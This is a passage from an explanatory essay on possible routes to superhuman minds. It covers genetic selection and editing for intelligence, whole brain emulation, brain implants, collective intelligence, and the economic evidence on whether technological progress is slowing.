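Gene editing would not require breeding. Hsu estimates that about 40 variants separate people one standard deviation apart, so an average edit would add about 0.4 points and a gain of 120 points would need roughly 320 edits. Neighbouring variants are a bigger problem for editing than for selection. Selection works even if the score counts only harmless neighbours, because an embryo inherits them together with the variants that affect intelligence, but editing a harmless neighbour would have no effect. *Embryo Selection For Intelligence*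 adds that each edit risks damage elsewhere in the DNA and that editors can't yet safely make more than a few. It also considers building a whole genome from scratch, which would remove any limit on the number of changes but might cost about $1 billion.

### How far could human genes go?

Hsu argues that human intelligence could go far beyond that of the cleverest people who have ever lived. Suppose 10,000 genetic variants affect intelligence and their effects add up. Helpful and harmful versions mostly cancel out, like heads and tails in a long run of coin tosses, so one standard deviation in intelligence corresponds to only about √10,000 = 100 helpful versions. Von Neumann, whom Hsu places perhaps six standard deviations above average, would have had about 600 more helpful versions than an ordinary person. Someone with nearly all the helpful versions would be about 100 standard deviations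 above average. Ordinary reproduction almost never produces such a person, because nearly every variant would have to be the helpful version by chance.

Hsu's figure of 100 standard deviations is too high even on his own assumptions, because he ignored how common each version is to keep the calculation simple. Elsewhere in the paper he describes a more realistic case, in which the average person carries 1,000 harmful versions and someone three standard deviations above average carries 900. Each standard deviation then corresponds to about 33 versions, so removing all 1,000 would gain about 30 standard deviations. His conclusion still holds, because a person as far beyond von Neumann as von Neumann was beyond average would be only 12 standard deviations above average.

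His best evidence comes from farming, where breeders have pushed inherited traits far outside the range of any wild ancestor. In an experiment that began in the late nineteenth century, breeders selected maize for oil content for over 100 generations, and the high and low strains now differ by about 32 times the original standard deviation. Wild chickens lay about one egg a month, while farm hens lay nearly one a day.

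An egg count is a much simpler goal than a good mind, though, and breeders could check it in every generation. Heavy laying also weakens hens' skeletons, because they draw calcium from them to make eggshell, and modern layers often break bones.

### What is on sale, and what is still in the laboratory

Embryo selection for intelligence has been on the market for some time. *These companies help parents try to pick their babies' traits* (Stein, 2026) describes Herasight, a company that screens embryos for disease risks and for traits such as height and IQ. In CBS News' *A fertility start-up offering embryo testing*, one woman said she had paid Nucleus about $10,000 to screen her embryos, mainly because she hoped to have a healthy baby. City News Service's *Super babies?* puts the cost of a full cycle at $50,000 to $200,000 and cites an estimate that hundreds of children had been born after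 such screening by 2025.

In its own paper, Nucleus estimates that picking the best of ten embryos adds about 7 IQ points over the average embryo parents would expect without the score. The company advertises 14 points, which is the expected gap between the best and worst of the ten.

Outsiders are sceptical of even that. The Infinitesimal's *Science fictions are outpacing science facts for polygenic embryo selection* estimates that a perfect score of the usual kind would gain only about 6 points from ten embryos. By the formula above, such a score would explain about 13 percent of the differences between siblings, whereas Nucleus claims 19 percent. The magazine Aporia, which is enthusiastic about Herasight's score, puts its correlation within families at about 0.36, which also works out at 13 percent, or about 6 points. *Embryo Selection For Intelligence* put the ceiling higher, at 9 points.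 Nucleus adjusted its figure upwards to allow for errors in the intelligence test, which may explain part of the gap between 19 and 13 percent. An independent team could settle much of this by testing both companies' scores on siblings whose data neither company had used.

In September 2026 the American advertising industry's watchdog recommended that Nucleus stop implying it could accurately identify the smartest embryo. Nucleus said it would appeal. Data on height suggest that the watchdog has a point. Karavani and colleagues took a genetic score that explained about 24 percent of the differences in height between people and tested it on 28 large families with adult children. Science News' *Why screening DNA for ‘designer babies’ probably won’t work* reports that the child with the best score was the tallest in only seven families and was shorter than the family average in five. Seven out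 of 28 is better than chance in families of about ten children, but it is far from accurate.

Nobody has yet compared the predictions with the adult IQs of children selected this way, because the oldest are still in primary school. *Foretelling the Future*, a review of embryo testing, calls polygenic screening experimental and notes that most of the data come from modelling. In December 2025 the American Society for Reproductive Medicine, the main professional body for American fertility doctors, concluded that the screening "should not be used clinically at this time."

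Iterated selection is much further away, because nobody has produced a baby from human eggs or sperm made from stem cells. The startup Conception is trying to turn blood cells into eggs, but City News Service describes this as early research. Scientists at Oregon Health & Science University reported in 2025 that they had made human eggs by placing the nuclei of skin cells in donated eggs. Fewer than one in ten of the eggs they fertilized developed for about six days, and the resulting embryos had abnormal chromosomes. The method also uses up a donated egg for every egg it makes, so it wouldn't supply the large numbers that selection needs. EA Forum's *Iterated embryo selection* cites forecasters who expected the first birth from stem-cell eggs or sperm in the mid-2030s. Iterated selection would come later, since the whole cycle would have to work reliably many times in a row.

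The law treats selection and editing differently. Parents in the United States can legally select embryos by polygenic score, but British clinics may test embryos only for serious medical conditions. Editing faces much stronger opposition. The Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the first gene-edited babies in 2018, and a court sent him to prison the following year. Congress had already barred the Food and Drug Administration from considering any trial that would start a pregnancy with an edited embryo. In May 2025 three international and American organizations for cell and gene therapy called for a ten-year worldwide moratorium on edits that children would inherit. A ban would slow this route, but it wouldn't be evidence that the route can't work. Public opinion may also shift. Shulman and Bostrom point out that the public disapproved of IVF too, until the first healthy baby was born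 in 1978.

### Predictions for people unlike anyone in the data

Most people in the large genetic studies have European ancestors, and the scores predict less accurately for everyone else. Carmi Lab's *Questions and answers on our paper*, by the team behind the 2019 study, says scores for height and IQ predict "considerably worse" in other populations. Merchant says the education score explains almost none of the variation among people of color. Aporia reports that Herasight's IQ score kept 64 percent of its predictive strength among Black Americans. If so, a gain of 7.4 points would fall to about 4.7. Larger and more varied studies should reduce this problem.

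They would do less to solve a related problem. If a score becomes less accurate when researchers move from one living population to another, it may fail badly for a genome unlike anyone's. Hsu argues that effects add up because most of the variants are rare, so any particular pair seldom occurs in the same person and interactions between them hardly affect the differences between people. This is a good reason to trust the sums for ordinary embryos, but interactions that were too rare to measure could matter when a laboratory changes hundreds of variants at once. The maize experiment suggests that simple sums can still work surprisingly far from the original population, at least for oil content.

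The same genes also affect other traits. The Carmi Lab notes that a genetic tendency towards higher IQ goes with a higher risk of autism and anorexia, but *Embryo Selection For Intelligence* argues that variants linked to intelligence mostly go with less disease. A small side effect hardly matters in one round of selection but could be serious after ten. Suppose that each standard deviation of IQ raises the underlying tendency towards some condition by a fifth of a standard deviation, and that 1 percent of people have the condition. A gain of 7 IQ points would raise the risk to about 1.3 percent, and a gain of 120 points would raise it to about 23 percent if the relationship stayed linear. A laboratory could also select against the condition, but only if it knew about it, and IQ would then rise more slowly.

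### More geniuses, or a superintelligence?

Even a modest gain in average IQ would greatly increase the number of exceptional people. About 1 person in 32,000 has an IQ above 160. If all parents used selection and their children gained 7 points on average, with the same spread, the figure would be about 1 in 4,900, or six and a half times as many. If only a tenth of parents did so, there would be about 55 percent more such people. That could speed up science noticeably, but none of these people would be superhuman, because some people are already as clever as they would be.

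MIRI's *New Paper* identifies iterated selection as possibly the only way of amplifying human intelligence, apart from brain emulation, with effects large enough to change how the development of advanced AI turns out. Choosing once among ten embryos can't produce a superintelligence even with perfect knowledge of the genes, since an average couple's best embryo would have an expected IQ of about 112. Ten rounds of selection might in theory raise the average to 230.

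An IQ of 230 would be hard to interpret. IQ scores only rank people, and a score of 190 already corresponds to about one person in a billion, or roughly eight people alive today. No human population could ever include enough people at 230 to calibrate a test. The number would come from adding up small genetic effects, and nobody could check it by testing the person. Others would have to judge such a person by their work, such as whether they solved problems that the best mathematicians had failed to solve for decades. They might do that and still be ordinary at running a company or settling a quarrel, which would fall short of superintelligence.

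Current evidence supports the claim that genetic selection can produce people who are somewhat more gifted, and probably more geniuses if many parents use it. It gives some support to the claim that human genes could produce a mind well beyond von Neumann's, because no known law of biology limits intelligence to that of the cleverest person so far. There is no direct evidence that genetic enhancement could produce a superintelligence, and several of the necessary steps have never worked in humans.

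The wait would also be long. If laboratories could run the full cycle on human cells by 2040, ten rounds would take until 2045, and the first children, born in 2046, would start research careers around 2070. Growing generations in a dish speeds up breeding, but nobody would know whether the tenth generation was brilliant, or even healthy, until those children grew up. A careful doctor would wait for those results before helping to create an eleventh generation.

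## Brain emulation, brain implants and networked people as routes

Some proposed routes to superhuman minds start with adult humans, so they don't require designing a mind from scratch or waiting for children to grow up. Engineers might copy an adult's brain into a computer, connect it to a computer with an implant, or link many people and machines so closely that they work as one mind.

### How to copy a brain

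Sandberg and Bostrom (2008), in *Whole Brain Emulation*, divide the job into scanning, interpretation and simulation.

Scanning would destroy the brain. After the person died, technicians would preserve the brain with chemicals, cut it into very thin slices and photograph each slice with an electron microscope. The thinnest nerve fibres are about 50 nanometres (millionths of a millimetre) wide. The experts whom Sandberg and Bostrom consulted therefore wanted slices 50 nanometres thick and images that show details as small as 5 nanometres. A human brain is about 93 millimetres high, so it would make nearly 1.9 million slices.

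To interpret the images, software would line them up, trace every neuron from slice to slice and find the synapses, the junctions where one neuron passes signals to another. It would also have to estimate each neuron's type and the strength of its connections from their appearance. A computer would then use this description to simulate, moment by moment, how each neuron responds to the signals that reach it. The emulation would also need a simulated body and surroundings to give the brain sensory input and muscles to control.

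Brain emulation is attractive because it wouldn't require anyone to understand how the brain produces intelligence. Engineers would only need to know how its parts behave and connect, much as a scribe can copy a book in a language she can't read. Sandberg and Bostrom also thought emulation gave researchers a well-defined goal, whereas in 2008 nobody could measure how far AI was from success.

Brain emulation assumes that a computer can reproduce a mind without simulating every physical detail of the brain. A program that emulates an old games console reproduces its memory and instructions without simulating the electric currents in its chips. Sandberg and Bostrom hope that brains can be simplified in a similar way, and they concede that emulation is infeasible if they can't. In an informal poll at their 2007 workshop, most experts thought an emulation would need to model at least the firing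 of individual neurons and at most the concentrations of chemicals inside them. Two suspected that it might also have to model the states of groups of proteins, which would take far more computing power.

### From a worm to a cubic millimetre of mouse

*State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) describes how far scientists have got in brain emulation research on five animals. A connectome is a complete map of the connections between neurons.

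| Animal | Neurons | Best map of the wiring | Human neurons for each of the animal's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roundworm | 300 | Whole nervous system | 290 million |
| Zebrafish larva | 100,000 | Whole brain scanned, checking under way | 860,000 |
| Fruit fly | 140,000 in the brain | Whole brain | 610,000 |
| Mouse | 70 million | 1 cubic millimetre, 0.2% of the brain | 1,200 |
| Human | 86 billion | 1 cubic millimetre, 0.00007% of the brain | 1 |

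The fly map, published in 2024, contains over 50 million synapses. Software traced the neurons, and then people spent 33 person-years correcting its mistakes. At the same rate per neuron, correcting a map of a human brain would take 20 million person-years.

The cubic millimetre of mouse cortex mapped in a 2025 publication holds about 120,000 neurons and 523 million synapses. It has fewer neurons than the fly's brain but about ten times as many synapses. People have checked only a small fraction of the mouse neurons, and they have fully checked 104 neurons in the human sample.

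In September 2026, Januszewski and Jain announced a map of a male fruit fly's entire central nervous system (*5 amazing visuals show how the male fruit fly’s brain map*). The map contains about 166,700 neurons, according to *Fruit fly brain AI is real* (Popular AI, 2026). It includes the nerve cord, the fly's equivalent of a spinal cord, which carries signals between the brain and the body.

### Why a map is not yet a mind

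Philip Shiu and colleagues turned the 2024 fly map into a working model. Every neuron in the model added up its incoming signals and fired when the total passed a threshold. The strength of each connection was its number of synapses multiplied by a constant, which was the same for all connections. They chose this constant so that stimulating the sugar-sensing neurons would strongly activate a neuron that extends the fly's mouthparts. Zanichelli and colleagues, who include Shiu, report that the model then agreed with 91 percent of 164 experimental results.

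That is impressive for a model with one adjustable number. But the tests mostly covered feeding and grooming, simple behaviours that biologists already understood well. The model's neurons also don't fire unless stimulated, and its connections never change, so it can't learn.

The startup Eon Systems claimed in March 2026 to have put a complete fly brain in a virtual body. Digitaltoo's *La mosca virtual con cerebro real* (2026) explains the method. Every 15 milliseconds, software converts events such as touching food into signals in the fly's sensory neurons, lets the brain model respond, and reads a few output neurons. Two types of output neuron control turning, one controls forward speed and one extends the mouthparts. These few signals replace nearly all the detailed commands that a real fly sends to its six legs.

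According to The Decoder's *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly*, Eon published code for the brain model, which came from Shiu's earlier work, but not for the connection to the body, which was new. The company planned to emulate a mouse within two years, although researchers have mapped only 0.2 percent of a mouse's brain.

The male fly map started a trend for videos of virtual flies playing computer games. Mineault (2026), in *Are flies playing Beat Saber?*, examined how they worked and concluded that "we have not uploaded flies". The creator of the best-known one admitted that he had overtrained the fly on a single music track and that the fly made little use of what it saw. Other programmers had trained a flexible program on top of the fly's wiring, so the wiring hardly mattered.

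He also notes that a connectome gives the number of synapses between two neurons but not their exact strength, their delay or the electrical properties of the cells. Researchers could guess these from the cells' shapes if they knew how shape relates to function, which is an unsolved problem.

The roundworm has only about 300 neurons, and scientists have had its wiring diagram, or connectome, since 1986, yet the best models still reproduce only a few of its behaviours. One team stimulated neurons in the worm's head and measured the effect on others, covering 23,433 pairs. Zanichelli and colleagues report that signals often took different paths from those the wiring suggested, because neurons also release chemicals outside their synapses. Anyone who expects a human emulation soon after a human connectome has to explain why the worm's connectome has not led to a full emulation in about forty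 years.

One explanation is that the worm modellers lacked good recordings of living neurons. Those recordings are improving, but nobody has yet recorded more than 90 percent of any animal's neurons at once. Recording is harder in mice because brain tissue scatters light, so microscopes can't see individual cells deep inside.

### What a human emulation would take

Mapping brains is getting much cheaper. Each neuron in the original worm map cost about $16,500, compared with about $100 in recent zebrafish projects. In 2023 the Wellcome Trust, a research charity, estimated that a whole mouse connectome would take up to 17 years and cost at least $7 billion. Asimov Press' *Building Brains on a Computer* now estimates that it could be done in about five years for $100 million. Scientists can swell the tissue to twenty times its size, so that ordinary light microscopes show the connections, and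 label each neuron with its own colour. AI software also traces neurons far more accurately than before.

If that estimate is right, mapping a mouse brain would cost about $1.40 per neuron, and mapping a human brain at the same rate would cost about $120 billion. Nobody has yet mapped a whole mouse brain this way, so the estimate could be far too low. The essay's author found the idea of human brain emulation absurd in 2023 but now expects the first one within a few decades.

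Computing power looks like a smaller obstacle. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that a simple model of a mouse neuron needs 15 to 30 kilobytes of memory. If human neurons need the same, a human brain's 86 billion neurons would fill the memory of 4,500 to 9,000 of the largest AI chips available in 2025. AI companies own far more than that. More detailed neuron models would require more chips, and the chips would have to exchange signals very quickly, but researchers have already run crude simulations of nearly human size. They still lack the information needed to make such a simulation behave like somebody's brain.

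Zanichelli and colleagues think that fewer than 500 people worldwide work directly on brain emulation, so a large increase in funding might speed it up a lot.

### Would the copy be any smarter?

A more accurate copy of a brain is no smarter than the original, so Chalmers expects that surpassing the original's intelligence would require another method. Engineers might alter the emulated brains, or study them to learn how thinking works.

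Hanson's reply, in effect, is that the copies don't need to be smarter than the people they were copied from. In his 2016 book *The Age of Em*, he imagines an economy of emulations, or "ems". Employers copy a few hundred exceptionally productive people in enormous numbers, and a typical em thinks about a thousand times faster than a human. He expects such an economy to double every month or so. Sandberg and Bostrom had likewise written that the economic impact of copyable brains "could be immense", in a passage Hanson quoted on his blog, Overcoming Bias.

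If a laboratory ran 10,000 copies of one first-rate neuroscientist at a hundred times human speed, they would do a million years of thinking every year. No copy would be cleverer than the original, but a group that could do in a year what would take a human institute centuries might qualify as a superintelligence, if its members worked together well.

An em could also experiment on copies of itself, as engineers do with other programs, while a human neuroscientist has to wait for animals to grow and heal. Doing this to a being that may be conscious would be ethically dreadful, and a law or the ems' own consciences might prevent it. If nothing did, each round of improvement might take days, and Chalmers's objection would then apply only to the first emulation.

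### What implants can do now

A brain implant uses electrodes to read signals from neurons or send signals to them. In 1993 Vinge guessed that even 100 bits a second, the information in 100 yes-or-no answers, would greatly help stroke patients who could otherwise only choose from menus. He thought connecting to the optic nerve might give about a million bits a second, but only if surgeons could place an enormous web of electrodes with great precision.

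The best results so far come from people who have lost the ability to speak. In 2023 Francis Willett and colleagues at Stanford reported that a woman with ALS, a disease that causes paralysis, could produce 62 words a minute by trying to say them. Sean Metzger and colleagues in San Francisco reached 78 words a minute with a woman who had had a stroke. In both trials the computer got about a quarter of the words wrong. The following year a team at UC Davis cut errors to under 3 percent with a man who used his implant at about 32 words a minute.

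English text carries roughly one bit of information per character, since readers can guess most letters from the ones before. At six characters a word, including the space, an implant that produces 78 words a minute conveys about 8 bits a second. Ordinary conversation, at around 160 words a minute, conveys about 16 bits a second. So these implants help patients greatly, but a healthy person can already communicate twice as fast by talking.

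Brain implants still record few neurons. The electrode grids used in most long-term human trials usually pick up well under 150 separate neurons. Newer probes have recorded about 100 at once during operations, typically for 10 to 20 minutes. Engineers will surely increase these numbers, as they have in mice, where they can record about a million neurons at once. But the mouse methods require genetic changes that doctors can't make in people.

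### Would a faster connection help?

Bostrom doubts that more bandwidth would make anyone much smarter. In *Superintelligence* he points out that the eye already sends the brain nearly 10 million bits a second, and that a large region of the brain is devoted to making sense of them. The slow step is understanding the data after they arrive, as when a student struggles to learn quantum mechanics from a textbook.

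Jieyu Zheng and Markus Meister reach a similar conclusion from measurements of behaviour. In *The Unbearable Slowness of Being* (2024), they estimate that people act at only about 10 bits a second, although their senses take in about a billion. A fast typist, for example, hits about ten keys a second, and each key carries about one bit. Computer games and memory contests give similar rates. On this view, a person with a high-bandwidth implant would still have only about 10 bits a second to send, so a telephone would work just as well.

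Some neuroscientists reply that the estimate of 10 bits a second leaves out most of what brains do. Someone who walks across rough ground while talking is constantly adjusting dozens of muscles, but the calculation includes only the words. This is a fair criticism of the estimate as a measure of the whole brain, but it does little to strengthen the case for implants, because sending a computer more data about her balance wouldn't make someone a better scientist.

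Another reply is that bits per second don't measure the quality of thought. A chess position usually has about 30 legal moves, so choosing one conveys at most 5 bits, even if it's a brilliant move that took a grandmaster ten minutes to find. That seems right, but it supports Bostrom, because a faster way to send the move wouldn't help the grandmaster find a better one.

An implant could still save time. If a scientist spends two hours of an eight-hour day typing and looking things up, an implant that eliminated those two hours would let her work at most a third faster, which would be valuable but hardly superhuman.

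The better hope is that implants might add thinking capacity, such as an artificial memory that feels like one's own. But each brain stores knowledge in its own way, so engineers would have to decode each customer's brain separately. Vinge suggested instead letting an animal embryo develop with access to artificial structures, which its brain might learn to use as it grew. He expected no success in the first years of such research, and using the method on people would again mean waiting for children to grow up. No implant has yet improved a healthy person's general reasoning.

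### Intelligence amplification and collective superintelligence

Vinge expected intelligence amplification to be easier than AI. He observed that engineers were already amplifying intelligence, mostly without noticing, whenever they made information easier to find or share. In 1993 he guessed that a person with a PhD and a good computer could get full marks on any written intelligence test. The projects he recommended included software to help groups stay focused, chess tournaments for teams of people and computers, and the internet, whose power he said people "vastly underestimated".

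Bostrom calls the possible end point a collective superintelligence, a system of many lesser minds that vastly outperforms any existing thinker or organization across many general fields. He imagines a planet like Earth with a million times as many people. Even if a genius like Einstein appeared only once in ten billion births, about 700,000 of them would be alive there at once. Such a system would do best on problems that people can divide into parts and work on separately.

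Two online projects show both the strengths and the limits of groups. In 1999 more than 50,000 people voted on moves in an internet chess game against Garry Kasparov, then the world champion. Advised by strong young players, they gave him a very hard game, but he won. Ten years later the mathematician Timothy Gowers invited anyone interested to work on an unsolved problem on his blog. In about five weeks, 27 people wrote some 800 comments and found the main ideas of a proof. Each contributor could check and build on what the others had written, so the work suited a group better than choosing a single move did.

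These groups did well by human standards but came nowhere near superintelligence.

### How long did people help chess computers?

Chess is a clear test of human-machine teams because the result of a game isn't open to dispute. Kasparov lost a match to the computer Deep Blue in 1997, and the next year he tried Vinge's idea in a match where both players used computers. In 2005 two American amateurs with three ordinary computers won an open tournament against teams that included grandmasters. They weren't great players, but they were very good at deciding which program to trust and which positions to examine more closely.

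Teams of humans and chess programs still outscored programs that played alone in a large online tournament in 2014. Within a few years, the programs were so strong that a human partner added little or nothing. Players in correspondence chess may consult computers, and nearly all games at the top level now end in draws. The teams therefore kept an edge for roughly fifteen to twenty years after a machine first beat the world champion. The end date is uncertain because few tournaments pitted teams against machines.

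In 2024, Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone combined the results of 106 experiments on people working with AI. On average, the teams did better than people alone, but worse than whichever of the two was better by itself. They tended to gain where the person was better than the machine and lose where the machine was better, often because people overruled good advice or accepted bad advice.

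Vinge's case for amplification faces a problem, because human-machine teams are most useful while the machine is weaker than the person at something important. As the machine improves, the team gets stronger, but more of its strength comes from the machine. If such a team ever became superhuman at research, it might soon do better without the human, and amplification would have become the AI route.

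### Starting a loop without advanced AI

Networks of people already form a feedback loop, since better communication helps researchers invent still better communication, but the loop has been slow. Vinge rated the internet as the fastest-moving of the projects he listed. More than five billion people have joined it since he wrote, yet world economic growth has not sped up, though it might have fallen without the internet. A network also can't copy its best members, and once everybody is connected it can grow only as fast as the population.

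Brain implants could start a cycle of improvement if people who had them designed much better ones, as Yudkowsky imagined. Nobody has yet done this, and each new round of implants would require new surgery and several years of medical trials.

Emulation is the only one of the three that could plausibly start a rapid loop without advanced AI. It would need AI software to trace neurons, but that software wouldn't have to think like a person. The loop might still begin slowly. If the first emulation of a good engineer cost $100 million a year to run and the price halved every two years, the copy would take about 20 years to become as cheap as an engineer on a $100,000 salary, unless the early copies found a way to bring the price down faster.

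## The case that technological progress is slowing

Every route to a superhuman mind depends on inventions that nobody has made yet. Some economists think that important inventions are becoming rarer, or at least more expensive, so they expect growth to slow rather than accelerate. They accept that phones and software keep getting better, but claim that recent improvements have changed people's lives less than earlier ones did and that each new one takes more work.

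### Inventions that can happen only once

The economist Robert Gordon made the best-known version of this case in *Is U.S. Economic Growth Over?* (2012), which divides modern growth into three industrial revolutions. The first, between 1750 and 1830, brought steam engines, cotton spinning and railways. The second, between 1870 and 1900, brought electricity, the internal combustion engine and running water. It took a century to have its full effect because later inventions, such as air conditioning and motorways, built on it. The third began around 1960 with computers.

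Gordon considers the second revolution by far the most important, and he argues that many of its benefits could happen only once. In 1885 the average housewife in North Carolina walked 148 miles a year while carrying 35 tons of water. Pipes ended that work, and no later invention can end it again. Travel sped up from the horse to the Boeing 707 in 1958, and Gordon says it has not sped up since. (Concorde did fly much faster, but airlines retired it in 2003 because too few passengers would pay for the speed.)

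His figures for American labour productivity, or output per hour worked, fit this story.

| Period | Growth per year | Time to double at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1891–1972 | 2.3% | 30 years |
| 1972–1996 | 1.4% | 50 years |
| 1996–2004 | 2.5% | 28 years |
| 2004–2012 | 1.3% | 54 years |

On this evidence, electricity and engines supported about eighty years of fast growth, while computers and the internet supported only eight. Gordon argues that the later growth was brief because computers had already replaced much routine office work by the 1980s, and because inventions since 2000 have mostly been for entertainment and communication.

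Gordon also sketched a future in which American income per person, having doubled in the 28 years from 1929 to 1957, takes from 2007 to 2100 to double again. He called this a fantasy, and much of it has little to do with technology, because it depends on six "headwinds", including an ageing population, inequality and debt. In *Why Has Economic Growth Slowed When Innovation Appears to be Accelerating?*, Gordon (2018) later found that American economic growth fell from 3.2 percent a year in 1970–2006 to 1.4 percent in 2006–16, and that slower productivity growth accounted for only half of the fall. His productivity figures are therefore better evidence about invention than his overall forecast is.

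The Bush Center's *Gordon's Challenge to Growth Believers* describes a choice that Gordon likes to offer audiences. They can keep everything invented before 2002, including indoor toilets and a Windows 98 laptop, but nothing invented since. Or they can keep everything invented since 2002 but give up running water and toilets. Audiences laugh because the choice is so easy. But it would be just as easy if he asked them to give up toilets for everything invented in the 1950s, a decade when productivity grew fast. The experiment shows that plumbing is extremely valuable, but it can't show whether progress in a given decade was fast or slow.

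Gordon's main argument has a similar problem. He is right that nobody can repeat the inventions of 1870 to 1970, but equally important ones may remain. The railway could also be invented only once, and electricity still came after it.

The economist Tyler Cowen disagrees with Gordon about this. His 2011 book *The Great Stagnation* argued that Americans had used up the "low-hanging fruit" of free land, easy technological gains and clever children who had never had the chance of a good education. But as *Ideas getting harder to find does not imply stagnation* points out, Cowen predicted in his subtitle that America would eventually feel better. At the end of 2020 he asked whether the stagnation was over, partly because of the new mRNA vaccines. In 2025 he called OpenAI's o3 model artificial general intelligence, yet he expected AI to add only about half a percentage point a year to economic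 growth. If he is right, one can give up the stagnation thesis without expecting a singularity.

### Counting inventions per head

In a 2005 paper, the physicist Jonathan Huebner tried to measure the rate of innovation. He took about 7,200 events from a reference book on the history of science and technology and divided the number in each period by world population. The rate peaked in 1873. By 2005 it had fallen to about seven innovations a year for every billion people, the same as in 1600, and he expected it to reach the level of the Dark Ages by 2024. He also found that American patents per head had peaked in 1915.

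Huebner's result depends heavily on dividing by population. A rate of seven innovations per billion people per year meant roughly 4 innovations a year in 1600, when the population was about 550 million, and about 45 in 2005, when it was 6.4 billion. The total had risen more than tenfold, even though much of the extra population lived in poor countries where few people had the schooling or equipment to invent anything. Huebner's figures suggest that the world was using its people badly rather than running out of ideas.

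Critics such as the futurist John Smart also objected to the list itself. Historians may need decades to recognize which recent inventions matter, so such a list can make the latest period look less inventive than it was. Kurzweil's lists of milestones have the opposite bias, towards recent events. Such lists are of little use for measuring a trend because they can be biased in either direction.

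The patent figures no longer support Huebner's argument either. American residents received about 500 patents per million people in 2019, compared with roughly 400 in 1915. This doesn't prove that people became more inventive, because companies now patent far more of what they do. Huebner also projected that the rate of innovation would fall to its Dark Ages level by 2024, but that year large trials showed that a twice-yearly injection prevents nearly all HIV infections.

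### Are ideas getting harder to find?

The strongest evidence for a slowdown compares the results of research with the effort that goes into it. Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, start from the equation

growth rate = research productivity × effective number of researchers.

They choose a measure of progress in each field, such as the number of transistors on a chip or the yield of a crop, and calculate how fast it grows. To count researchers, they divide spending on research by the wage of a highly skilled worker, so the figure also reflects spending on laboratories and equipment. Research productivity is the growth rate divided by that figure.

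If 100 researchers once raised crop yields by 2 percent a year, and it now takes 400 to do the same, research productivity has fallen by three-quarters, even though yields are growing as fast as before. Exponential growth can therefore continue while ideas get harder to find, as long as somebody keeps paying for more researchers.

Bloom and his colleagues found this pattern in almost every field they examined.

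| Field | Period | Research effort rose by a factor of | Research productivity fell by a factor of | Time to halve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole US economy | 1930s–2000s | 23 | 41 | 14 years |
| Computer chips | 1971–2014 | 18 | 18 | 10 years |
| Corn yields | 1969–2009 | 23 | 52 | 7 years |
| Soybean yields | 1969–2009 | 23 | 19 | 9 years |
| New drugs | 1970–2015 | 9 | 5 | 20 years |

Chips are the clearest case. Transistor counts kept doubling about every two years, but by 2014 each doubling took 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. In medicine, each published cancer trial was associated with more than eight years of life saved per 100,000 people in the mid-1980s, but just over one by 2006, although this figure had risen between 1975 and the mid-1980s.

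A brief comment in Equitable Growth's *Should-Read* questions the use of a constant *percentage* gain as the benchmark. Suppose a team of plant breeders adds 2 bushels an acre every year. That is 2 percent growth when the yield is 100 bushels, but only 1 percent when it reaches 200. By the study's measure, the breeders' productivity has halved, although they add as many bushels each year as before.

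This is a fair point about the word "harder", but it doesn't support the expectation that a team of constant size can sustain exponential growth. If the team adds 2 bushels every year, growth is linear, and a singularity needs growth that speeds up.

Another objection is that Americans use ideas from all over the world, so a measure of research productivity shouldn't count only American research. But research has grown quickly in other rich countries too, and including it leaves the fall in productivity about the same or makes it larger.

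The study also estimates that, across the whole economy, each 1 percent improvement in technology makes the next 1 percent about 3 percent harder to achieve. Technology therefore ends up growing about a third as fast as research effort. Effort grew by about 4.3 percent a year, enough to sustain technological growth of only about 1.4 percent.

The slowdown view's most serious forecast follows from this estimate. Countries raised their research effort quickly by educating more people and moving more of them into research, and they can't do that for ever. Birth rates are also falling. If research effort stopped growing while technology was improving at 1 percent a year, the estimate implies that the rate of improvement would drop to half a percent within about 33 years and keep falling. A shortage of new scientists would be enough to cause this, even without a disaster or ban.

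### Fewer papers that change direction

In a 2023 paper in *Nature*, Michael Park, Erin Leahey and Russell Funk looked for a slowdown in research itself. They scored 45 million scientific papers and 3.9 million patents based on citation patterns in the five years after each was published.

The score is based on the idea that a disruptive paper makes people stop citing the work it was built on. Each later paper counts as +1 if it cites the paper but none of its references, −1 if it cites both, and 0 if it cites only the references. The score is the average of these values. For example, if six later papers cite only the new paper, two cite it along with its references, and two cite only the references, the score is (6 − 2)/10 = 0.4.

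Between 1945 and 2010, the average disruptiveness score for papers fell by more than 90 percent in every broad field. The average for patents fell by about 80 to 90 percent between 1980 and 2010. But the number of highly disruptive works stayed about the same each year, while the total number of papers grew enormously. This resembles the result for chips, where far more research effort produced about the same amount of progress.

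In 2024 Vincent Holst and colleagues argued that much of the decline is an error in the data. If a database has no record of a paper's references, no later paper can be counted as citing them, so the paper automatically scores a perfect 1. Older papers are more likely to have missing references, and Holst's team found that many works recorded as having none did have some. Plotting software had also hidden these perfect scores in the original charts. When the team excluded the perfect scores, most of the decline disappeared.

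Park, Leahey and Funk replied that the decline remains statistically significant even with the exclusions their critics recommend, and that the critics' database has nearly three times as many papers without recorded references as the one they used. Other researchers have objected that papers now have longer reference lists. A later author who cites 60 works instead of 20 is more likely to cite both a paper and something it was based on, which lowers the paper's score even if science hasn't changed.

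Some decline probably remains after these corrections, but the figure of over 90 percent is no longer reliable. The evidence on research effort is better because it uses crop yields, drug approvals and transistor counts, which don't depend on citation habits.

### Looking for an economic singularity

In *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (2021), the economist William Nordhaus asked what we should see in the statistics if a singularity were coming. He uses "singularity" to mean a sharp acceleration in economic growth, so he doesn't test for superintelligence.

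In Nordhaus's model, firms can substitute computers and software for workers. A simulation described in Hanson's blog post *Failed Singularity Model* holds the number of workers constant and lets technology make capital 10 percent more effective each year. The result depends crucially on the elasticity of substitution, which measures how readily firms switch to whichever input gets cheaper. Nordhaus sets it at 1.25. When it is above 1, capital's share of income rises as machines get cheaper. The economy then relies increasingly on the input that improves fastest, so growth accelerates even though the rate of innovation stays constant.

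The model makes several predictions, which a forum post, *Are we approaching the singularity?*, sets out along with the results.

| What should happen as a singularity approaches | What Nordhaus found |
|---|---|
| Productivity growth rises | It was falling |
| Capital's share of income approaches 100% | It was rising, but would take about a century |
| Capital goods become very cheap | Apart from computers, prices were falling slowly |
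| The stock of capital grows relative to output | It was slowly shrinking |
| Information makes up most of the capital stock | Its share was rising, but would take over a century |
| Wages grow faster and faster | Wage growth was falling |

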